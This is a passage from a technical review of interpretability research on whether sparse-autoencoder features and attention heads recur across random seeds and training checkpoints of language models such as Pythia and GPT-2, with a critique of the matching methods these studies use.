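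In real dictionaries, the matching rule seems to matter less than in the example. Paulo and Belrose found that nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same share of matched features as the other rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also tried both rules, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

### Retraining the SAE on the same model

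Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and used the same 8 billion training tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. They shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Each comparison used a single language model, so differences between models can't explain the unshared features.

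When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. They attribute the differences to the many local minima of the loss, which mean that training from different starting weights can produce different dictionaries.

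A feature without a match can still have a clear meaning. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 when tested on new text. The one-to-one assignment paired it with a feature for short groups of characters inside longer words, with a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

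The share of matched features depends heavily on the SAE and is usually lower for larger dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports match rates across SAE seeds of 91.8% for 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, though the largest SAE also used twice as many active features per token. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with 15 features five times and found an average match of 93.3%.

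The share of features that recur also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE that both explained about 86% of the variance in one layer of GPT-2. In the L1 SAE, 76% of features recurred in nearly every retrained copy, compared with 62% in the TopK SAE. But the L1 SAE needed 91 active features per token, while the TopK SAE needed 32. The 30% figure for Llama is therefore a result for one kind of large TopK dictionary, not a general limit on how many features recur.

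### Which features come back

Comparing two SAEs can show only whether a feature recurred once. To estimate how often each feature recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2. They estimated a feature's chance of reappearing as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that had a match, so a feature with matches in 76 of them had an estimated chance of 80%.

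On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Around 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Training for longer reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Removing randomly chosen stable features affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their activating less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to simpler patterns, according to automatic explanations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

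SAEs trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights had very few features that recurred across SAE seeds, yet many of their features still received good scores for automatic explanations. A good score is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real. Recurrence is a better test, at least for telling a trained model from an untrained one.

#### Unstable features in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features come from a region of the activation space that every SAE finds but each divides up differently. For example, any two directions in a plane that are not parallel can be combined to reach every point in it. If a model uses many directions within a plane, two SAEs can describe the plane equally well with different sets of directions.

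They tested the idea on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation was a sum of 8 features from a set of 100. Eighty of the 100 pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of retrained SAEs.

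In GPT-2, the directions that best summarised the unstable features of one SAE also summarised those of other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost equally well on another. However, the unstable features occupied a region much larger than a plane, filling the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. The stable features filled about 620, but there were five times as many of them, and a larger set of directions tends to fill more dimensions even if the directions are random. Comparing sets of equal size would give a fairer estimate of the gap.

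Gerasimov and colleagues say that the artificial example shows how instability can arise but does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. Still, their results suggest that before reporting that an SAE lacks a feature, a researcher should check whether a combination of the SAE's other features covers the same direction.

#### Predicting stability from one SAE

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single dictionary. They trained three SAEs with different seeds on one Pythia-70M model. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. When the SAEs used 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable.

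The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random stable feature above a random unstable one, was 0.816, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency and 0.5 for guessing. Combining crowding and frequency with four other statistics gave an AUROC of 0.869.

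Features with close neighbours were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought crowded regions would give an SAE more freedom to choose different directions. To test whether features in crowded regions matched by luck, since many directions lie nearby, they randomly rotated the other dictionary. No feature then passed the 0.7 threshold, and crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest matches. The matches found before rotation also activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

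The scores may be somewhat higher than they would be in everyday use. Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two other SAEs, and these are probably the hardest to classify. A check with five seeds gave similar results, but all the SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which may make their features easier to match. At 256 active features per token, the SAEs mostly failed to train properly, and only 3% of features were stable.

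The same six statistics also predicted feature stability in SAEs for larger Pythia models. Stability still meant that a feature recurred in another SAE trained on the same model, so a high score does not mean that the feature would form if someone retrained the language model.

### Separating the model seed from the SAE seed

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all varied only the SAE seed. When the model seed varies too, either seed can cause the dictionaries to differ. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on each of two Pythia-160M runs and finds that the dictionaries share 35% of their features. If two SAEs trained on a single run shared only 42%, retraining the model would account for just seven percentage points of the 65% that the dictionaries don't share.

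To separate the two causes, the researcher can vary both seeds:

| | Same model run | Run with a different model seed |
|---|---|---|
| Same SAE seed | Should give identical dictionaries, so it checks that SAE training is repeatable | Changes the model, but the shared SAE starting weights may create false matches |
| Different SAE seed | Shows the effect of the SAE seed alone | Shows the combined effect of both seeds |

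The most useful comparison is between the two cells in the bottom row. Both use different SAE seeds, so any extra loss of matches in the right-hand cell is due to the model. Training three SAEs on each of two runs produces six pairs from the same run and nine from different runs, which give some idea of how much the match rate varies by chance.

Using the same SAE seed for both models can mislead, even though it seems to hold the SAE constant. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studied models before and after pruning, which removes some of their weights. Fewer than 4% of features matched between SAEs trained on one model with different seeds, under a strict rule that two features match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. The match rate was 50% to 80% between an original model and a lightly pruned one. The paper presents this as evidence that light pruning preserves many features.

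The pruning comparisons used seed 0 as their reference. If both SAEs in each pair started from that seed, part of the high match rate may come from their shared starting weights. Repeating the comparison with different seeds for the two SAEs would show how large that part is. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers told them that every SAE had the same seed, which may have helped other researchers match features between neighbouring layers.

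The same feature can point in different directions in models trained from different seeds, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Cosine similarity between their features is therefore meaningless unless researchers first align the models. Researchers usually compare when the features activate instead, as they do with neurons.

#### The closest test so far

Wang and colleagues came closest to this design. They mainly wanted to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. To see how much of any difference came from other sources, they also trained a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, and another set on a Pythia model with a different seed. They ran a million tokens through the models and found the highest correlation between each feature in the original set and any feature in the comparison set:

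| What changed | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Model seed | 0.76 |
| Architecture, from Pythia to Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing only the SAE seed reduced the average from 1 to 0.81, and changing the model seed as well reduced it by another 0.05. Most of the mismatch between the two Pythia runs therefore came from the SAE seed. Without the comparison in the first row, a researcher could have attributed the whole drop of 0.24 to the model seed, about five times the 0.05 it added.

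The size of the model's effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from only one retrained model and one extra set of SAEs. If another set of SAEs on the original model had averaged 0.78, the estimated effect would have been only 0.02. Wang and colleagues also let each feature match any of almost 295,000 features across all layers, without subtracting the correlation expected by chance. Their SAEs used an L1 penalty, and the SAE seed would probably have had a larger effect with TopK SAEs.

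An average can also hide a group of features for which the model seed matters more. Features with near-perfect matches were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, while features that GPT-4o rated as more complex tended to have lower correlations. This relationship was clear when the model seed changed and weaker when only the SAE seed changed, which hints that complex features may be such a group. However, two complex features can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example, so a lower correlation does not always mean a different feature.

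Measures that compare whole dictionaries need the same control. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two SAEs trained on Pythia-70M that differed only in seed. Their average similarity within a layer was 0.376, on a scale where an SAE compared with itself scores 1. A score of 0.35 between SAEs from two different models would look low next to 1, but it would be almost as high as the score between these two SAEs from the same model.

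### Do model seeds differ by a rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* uses rotations to align nine runs of Pythia-70M that differ in model seed. When an SAE trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations without the rotation, explained variance was negative in most layers. With the rotation, it was between 0.85 and 0.99.

The paper compared several mathematical properties of the rotations with those of uniformly random rotations and found no detectable difference. This fits the earlier point that a run's residual-stream coordinates are arbitrary.

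However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the runs share individual features. In the paper's small bracket-counting model, the SAE also reconstructed random noise that had the same average and covariance as the real activations. Reconstruction scores were 0.94 to 0.98 for the noise and 0.97 to 0.99 for rotated activations from another run. A rotation may therefore only need to line up the directions in which the activations vary most to produce good reconstruction.

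A stricter test is whether the same features activate on the same tokens. The paper applied one run's SAE to both runs, which avoids differences between SAE seeds. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two runs from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. After rotation, between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore recovers a good deal of shared structure but leaves many features without a close counterpart in most or all layers. Some of these mismatches may be due to imperfect alignment, and some to real differences between the runs.

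The paper also reports that SAEs trained separately on each run had closely matching decoder directions even without rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with its main claim. If the two residual streams differ by a random rotation, a feature's direction in one run should be unrelated to its direction in the other. The best match among 4,096 random directions in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16.

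The high similarity may arise because the SAEs all started from the same weights and changed little during training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* does not state the SAE seeds, but it used only about 65,000 tokens to train and evaluate each SAE on Pythia, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used. Retraining the SAEs with different seeds and more text would show whether the similarity remains high.

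The practical claims also need more testing. According to the paper, the rotation can transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change a model's behaviour. For Pythia, however, it reports results only for unrotated vectors, which disrupted the other runs' predictions more than those of the run they came from. This shows that the vectors need some correction, but not that the rotation provides it.

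### Following features through training

Comparing checkpoints of one run raises the same matching problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* trained an SAE on a Pythia-70M run at step 3,000, where it explained 91% of the variance. At step 143,000 of the same run, the SAE did worse than predicting the average, though a rotation raised its explained variance to 73%. A separate SAE for each checkpoint would fit better, but the SAE seed would make many features seem to appear or disappear.

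A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. For each token, it combines the activations from every checkpoint and gives each feature a single activation *fᵢ*. Each checkpoint *t* has its own decoder, however, so a feature can have a different direction *dᵢₜ* at each one. The training loss is

loss = Σₜ ‖*hₜ* − *ĥₜ*‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢₜ*‖

where *hₜ* is the activation vector at checkpoint *t* and *ĥₜ* is its reconstruction. The penalty includes the length of each direction. If a feature is no help in reconstructing a checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there towards zero. Suppose a feature's direction has a length of 0 at step 512, 0.2 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 5,000. The natural reading is that the feature began to form between steps 512 and 1,000 and was in place by step 5,000.

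Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints. They found two main groups of features. Some were present in the untrained model, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Around then, the features' directions also turned sharply, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier ones, and then changed much more slowly for the rest of training.

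In the 6.9B model, features that depend on the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to repeated sequences or to the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These ranges are for features in one layer and do not show when the attention heads behind them formed.

More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

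They also report that most features persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints after forming. The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, with 20 of the 32 before step 10,000, so this is not the same as 60% of training. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 21 checkpoints (66%), while one that formed at step 10,000 could be present in at most 12.

#### When a feature matters to the output

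A direction's length shows how strongly a feature is present, but the model may make little use of that feature. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured how much each feature affects the model's performance on a particular task. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to prefer "the students are" to "the students is", for example.

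For each checkpoint, they estimated the feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct word would fall if they set the feature's activation to zero. They then divided its absolute value at each checkpoint by the sum of the absolute values across checkpoints to get the relative indirect effect (RelIE). If a feature's indirect effects at three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, the sum is 0.20 and the RelIE values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the feature matters most at the last checkpoint.

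Bayazit and colleagues applied this to Pythia-1B after 1 billion tokens, after 4 billion, and at the end of training, which they count as 286 billion. These are some of the features they describe:

| What the feature responds to | RelIE at 1B tokens | At 4B | At 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
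| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the most important features mostly detected particular words or pieces of words. Later, more of them detected grammatical categories. Accuracy on the task rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but new features kept becoming important.

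The same broad pattern appeared in OLMo-1B. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features for individual languages were later replaced by features shared by several languages, such as one for relative pronouns. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

RelIE omits the sign and size of a feature's effects. Because it uses absolute values, a feature that helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another can have the same values as one that always helped. It also shows only proportions, so a feature with tiny effects can look the same as one with large effects. Anyone using RelIE should therefore report the original effects as well. Those effects are estimated from the model's gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates do not guarantee a causal relationship. They also labelled the features by hand, which they say is partly subjective.

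#### What crosscoders leave open

A crosscoder also starts from random weights, so training it with another seed might produce a different dictionary. Bayazit and colleagues trained theirs with three seeds, and all three crosscoders reconstructed the activations well. This does not establish that the same features would appear each time, because SAEs with very different features can have similar reconstruction quality. The order of events during training may be more reliable than the individual features, but a study would need to repeat the analysis for each crosscoder seed to confirm this.

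Both studies also fix the model seed. Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B have only one public run each, but researchers could repeat the smaller of Ge and colleagues' two analyses on the 160M PolyPythias runs. Steps 256 to 2,000 would be especially interesting because Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of models trained with different seeds diverge during those steps, just as most features begin to form.

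*Learning to Read Out* (2026) provides further crosscoders for 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, and of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. These make it easier to compare features across model sizes, but they do not add new seeds for the Pythia models.

### What would show that a feature depends on the model seed

To show that a feature depends on the model seed, a researcher would have to rule out the SAE seed first. One way would be to:

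1. Train several SAEs with different seeds on run A and keep the features that appear in nearly all of them.
2. Train several more on run B, with the same settings and text but new SAE seeds.
3. Run the same tokens through both models and look for features in run B whose activations closely match, including in nearby layers.
4. If a feature has no match, use the regression test described earlier for neurons to check whether run B has the information but its SAEs divide it up differently.
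5. Repeat the comparison with more model seeds, and ablate the feature in the runs that have it to check that it affects their behaviour.

Starting with stable features matters because unstable ones can easily seem to differ between models by chance. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of appearing in any SAE trained on either run. With three SAEs on each run, it would appear in all three for run A and none for run B one time in 64. Among 1,000 such features, about 16 would wrongly seem to depend on the model seed. A feature with a 95% chance of appearing would be missing from all three SAEs for run B only about one time in 8,000.

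None of the studies described here has run this test or shown that a particular feature depends on the model seed. Wang and colleagues measured a small average effect from one retrained model, without checking which of its features were stable across SAE seeds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared many more runs and found features that correlated weakly between runs, but did not test whether those features would recur in another SAE trained on the same run.

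PolyPythias includes the models needed for a full test at 160M parameters. If a stable feature were missing from some runs, the six special runs at that size could help determine whether the starting weights or the batch composition was responsible.

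## Comparing attention heads across seeds

Attention heads are easier to compare than features in one respect, because they are part of the model itself and a researcher doesn't need to train a second network, with its own seed, to find them. But as with neurons, their numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Head 5.1 (head 1 in layer 5) may attend to the previous word in one run and do something unrelated in another, so a researcher has to match heads by what they attend to or by what they do.

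Bali and colleagues matched attention heads across seeds by what they attend to. Attention weights refer to positions in the text, and every run gets the same text, so the weights of two heads can be compared directly, without the rotation that residual stream vectors need.

### Matching heads by their attention patterns

To score a head in one run, the researchers compared it with the heads in every other run of the same design:

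1. Run 100 prompts through both models and record each head's attention weights as a table, with a row for each token and a column for each token it could attend to.
2. Turn each table into one long vector, and calculate the cosine similarity between the head's vector and that of every head in the same layer of the other run.
3. Average the similarities over the prompts, and keep the highest.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs, and average the results.

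The final average is the head's stability. For head *h* and *N* runs,

stability(*h*) = 1/(*N* − 1) Σₙ maxⱼ *s*(*h*, *j*)

where *n* stands for each of the other runs, *j* for each head in the same layer of that run, and *s* for the average similarity over the prompts. Attention weights are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

The score depends on the length of the text. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that always attends to the first. In a text of three tokens, the first token can attend only to itself, and the second token's previous token is also the first. The heads therefore differ only at the third token, and their similarity is 2/3. In a text of *n* tokens it is 2/*n*, which gives 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 words. They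 attribute this to greater variability in longer texts, but some of the fall may come from the way the score depends on length.

The method also lacks a baseline like the rotated layers that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons. The best of 16 candidates tends to score higher than the best of eight, and one head can be the best match for several others.

### Which heads recur

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models in 26 designs, and the trained models are public. Twenty-four of the designs were small, with two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of these had no feed-forward blocks. They trained each small design on 2 billion tokens of web text with 50 seeds, twice as many as the MultiBERTs have. The other two designs copied GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and had five seeds each and 9 billion tokens. All 26 designs came in pairs that differed only in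 the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The twelve-layer models were also trained on a different and larger set of text, so the comparison between two, four and eight layers is better evidence about the effect of depth.

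Allowing matches across layers raised the scores only slightly. For most heads, the best match was still in the same layer, though heads in the middle layers often matched best with one in a neighbouring layer.

These results could mean that heads in the middle of a model really vary more between runs. But a head can also score highly because all the heads in its layer are alike, so almost any of them would match it well. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its own layer and found that heads were most alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle. Suppose an early head's best match in another run has a similarity of 0.95, but its average similarity to all the heads in that layer is 0.90. A middle-layer head might have a best match of 0.70 and an average of 0.30. The middle-layer head would be less stable but have a much more specific counterpart.

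Heads often look alike because they put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) found sinks even in Pythia-14M and even when the input was random tokens. If two heads both put 80% of their attention on the first token but each put the remaining 20% on a different word, their similarity for that row is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. Heads usually copy very little from the first token, so the 20% on which they differ may account for most of what they contribute. Bali and colleagues do not discuss sinks, so it's unclear how much sinks raised their scores.

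Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter less. They set each head's output to zero in one run and measured how much worse the model predicted the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this drop in performance with the heads' stability. The correlations became more negative in deeper layers, so unstable heads there tended to matter more than stable ones. If this holds, the heads a researcher would most want to explain in those layers are the least likely to recur in other runs. However, Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be beyond ±0.71 to pass the usual significance test, so the overall trend is more believable than the value for any one layer.

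### How the optimiser changes the result

Half of the designs used Adam, a standard optimiser, with no weight decay. The other half used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Weight decay clearly increased stability in the models without feed-forward blocks. Among the models with feed-forward blocks, it clearly increased stability in those with 8 or 12 layers but made little difference in the shallower ones. The two versions of each design predicted text about equally well.

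A low score can therefore depend on the optimiser settings as well as the architecture and dataset. Two laboratories could train equally good models on the same text and find different amounts of agreement between their seeds just because one used weight decay. When head stability differs between two suites, the optimiser settings are worth checking before other explanations.

Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights, which help set a head's attention scores, were less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer designs, and was −0.51 and −0.82 in the two versions of GPT-2 Small. (Nearly all the two-layer designs have a correlation of −1, but with two layers it can only be 1 or −1.) The researchers also confirmed that the heads' outputs were smaller with AdamW, and suggest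 that controlling weight growth makes heads more consistent.

Smaller weights could also raise the similarity score by spreading heads' attention more evenly, without making the heads more alike in function. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, which become attention weights of 88% and 12%, and a head in another run gives them the reverse scores. Their similarity is 0.27. If weight decay halves the scores, the attention weights become 73% and 27%, and the similarity rises to 0.65, although the two heads still attend most to different tokens. Comparing how evenly heads spread their attention in the Adam and AdamW models would show whether this matters.

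Attention sinks are another possible cause, but probably a minor one at this level of weight decay. When Gu and colleagues trained small models in the style of Meta's Llama, 15.2% of heads had a sink with no weight decay, 18.2% at a weight decay of 0.1, and 41.1% at 0.5.

The eight-layer comparison better isolates the effect of weight decay. In the GPT-2 Small pair, the AdamW models also had twice the learning rate, so weight decay may not explain all of their improvement.

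### When several heads share a job

As with neurons, matching heads one at a time can make two runs look less similar than they are. Suppose a head in run A always attends to the previous token, while two heads in run B each put half their attention on the previous token and half on the first. In a long text, neither head in run B will have a similarity above about 0.71 with the head in run A, though together they can copy the same information. The two heads might also split the work by word type, with one handling nouns and verbs and the other everything else. If each covers half the tokens and attends to the first token the rest of the time, the highest similarity is only 0.5.

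Language models spread work over several heads. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. In one task, the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and has to predict 9. They took the first checkpoint at which a run succeeded and the one just before it, then replaced the attention patterns of heads in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one. Across their tasks, changing more heads at once raised the probability of the right answer further, and no single head accounted for the whole improvement. Some of these heads did different jobs. One attended to the previous token and another copied the answer, and the task needed both.

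Xu (2026) gives a clearer example of overlap in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a study of three models with about a billion active parameters each. The models read a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and have to name the other person. Pythia-1B normally gets 90.4% right. Ablating the five later heads that attend most selectively to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and ablating five that attend to the wrong name lowered it by 33 points. Ablating both groups lowered it by 53 points, so a researcher who tested only the first group would have concluded that those heads do nothing useful.

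Attention patterns can also exaggerate similarity, because where a head attends and what it copies depend on separate weights. In Xu's study, ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia-1B's accuracy by 82 points but raised OLMo-1B's by 6. This shows that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. It doesn't show that seeds of one model would differ like this, because the two models differ in design and training text. A shared pattern also doesn't imply a shared mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's attention sink to three interacting components, and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of them.

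Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it, and that the choice of optimiser had no major effect on its stability. This fits the idea that models trained from different seeds perform similar computations but divide them differently among their heads. But the two stability scores aren't on the same scale. The residual stream score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs that produce similar activations in one run also do so in another. CKA ignores rotations, and the stream also contains the original token vectors and the output of every earlier layer. We therefore can't use a CKA of 0.9 and a head similarity of 0.7 to work out how much more similar the residual streams are than the heads. Bali and colleagues also warn that CKA can mislead in comparisons between seeds.

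The regression test described earlier for neurons could also reveal shared jobs, by predicting a head's attention pattern in run A from the patterns of all the heads in the same layer of run B. The researcher would then ablate the whole group in run B and check whether this has the same effect as ablating the single head in run A.

### The same time but different places

Matching every head to its closest counterpart is not the only option. A researcher can also define a job in advance and look in each run for heads that do it. Trott did this for previous-token heads, using the average share of attention that a head gives to the token just before the current one:

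score(*h*) = 1/(*n* − 1) Σᵢ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the one before it, and the sum runs from the second token of a sentence to the last, token *n*. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Trott measured this on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and recorded the highest score of any head at each checkpoint.

In all 36 runs (nine seeds at each of four model sizes), the highest score began to climb at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation, with the rise starting between steps 512 and 2,000. The average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at roughly the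 same time correlate strongly.

The layer in which the heads formed was less predictable. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The layer varied even more between model sizes, though the strongest previous-token heads tended to be in the middle layers.

Scores in larger models started to climb slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached higher values. Part of this difference may come from recording only each model's highest score. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so the larger model's highest score would tend to be higher even if individual heads developed in the same way at both sizes.

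The learning-rate schedule may partly explain the shared timing, as it may for the phases that Fehlauer and colleagues found. If so, changing the schedule would shift the timing for every seed.

#### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott (2025) found much the same in *Start Making Sense(s)*, which looks at how models use context to interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" (food) and "friendly lamb" (an animal). They looked for heads that attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. They also measured how well the distance between a model's vectors for the noun in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

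One study tested nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the match with human ratings improved sharply at similar points. The head that attended most to this word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This is not quite an independent confirmation of Trott's result, because the clarifying word always came immediately before the noun, so any previous-token head would pass the test. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main Pythia-14M run by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3.1 still attended to "friendly", but head 3.2, which had the highest score on the original sentences, switched to "of". They did not repeat this check on the nine seeds, so the heads in layers 3 and 4 may include some that attend to the clarifying word and others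 that attend to whatever word comes before the noun.

They also tested whether the main run depends on these heads by ablating them, which meant setting the weights that control their attention to zero. The model's vectors then predicted the human ratings less well than when other heads in the layer were ablated. Head 3.1 mattered more early in training and head 3.2 more later, so comparing only final checkpoints could match heads whose importance changed differently during training. In Pythia-410M, ablating the six best candidates had a far smaller effect, perhaps because other heads in that larger model perform some of the same functions.

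Baherwani and colleagues found less consistent timing in the number-repetition task, which also depends on attention. Pythia seeds of the same size first succeeded at widely different points in training. Some of the smaller models never succeeded, though all ten runs at each of 160M and 410M did. They counted a run as successful once its top prediction was correct on one prompt, which is a much narrower test than average attention over ten stories. But the task also needs parts other than a previous-token head, so a run can have that head by step 2,000 and still lack another part much later.

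### Claims about a run and claims about a recipe

Trott proposes five ways in which a finding about one model might carry over to others. The table applies them to previous-token heads in the Pythia seeds:

| Kind of agreement | What would have to recur | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some head does the job | Every run has a head with the right attention pattern, but Trott did not test its effect on predictions |
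| Developmental | It forms at the same point in training | Strong, at around step 1,000 |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Limited |
| Relational | It works with the same kinds of other heads | Not tested |
| Configurational | Its weights or activations have the same geometry | Not tested |

Trott considers only functional agreement strictly necessary for two heads to count as the same. The other kinds of agreement strengthen the case and show which details of a finding should carry over. Trott also suggests starting with functions defined in terms of tokens, such as attending to the previous token or continuing a repeated sequence. These follow directly from the task of predicting the next token, so many models are likely to learn them. A function defined by a human concept may not correspond to any single component.

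"Head 5.1 attends to the previous token" is therefore a claim about one run. It can be true and useful, for example to someone who wants to edit that model, but it gives no reason to look at head 5.1 in a run with a different seed. "A head that attends to the previous token forms by about step 2,000" can be a claim about the training recipe, because it can be tested on other seeds. The claim can include a position if the position holds across seeds, as with "in layer 3 or 4" for Pythia-14M.

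Such a claim should also name the model sizes, the optimiser and the number of seeds. Even if the head appears in all nine of nine seeds, the share of runs that would develop it could be as low as about 72%, by the 5% threshold used earlier. If the claim is about what the head does for the model, and not just where it attends, the researcher also has to ablate the matching head in every seed. Neither Trott nor Rivière and Trott did this.

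## Dating the formation of circuits from checkpoints

A previous-token head is useful mainly when a later head, such as an induction head, reads the information it has copied. To find out when a model acquired a whole circuit, a researcher has to date both the heads and the behaviour they produce, and check that the heads were already working together. Saved checkpoints allow this without new training.

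### The first dated circuit

Olsson and colleagues dated when induction heads form by tracking two measurements through training. The first was in-context learning, measured as how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The second was a prefix-matching score for each attention head, based on how strongly the head attends, when a sequence repeats, to the token that came next the previous time.

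In models with more than one layer, both measurements rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The in-context learning score went from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of the run, with little difference between model sizes. The models' predictions also changed as induction heads would change them. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

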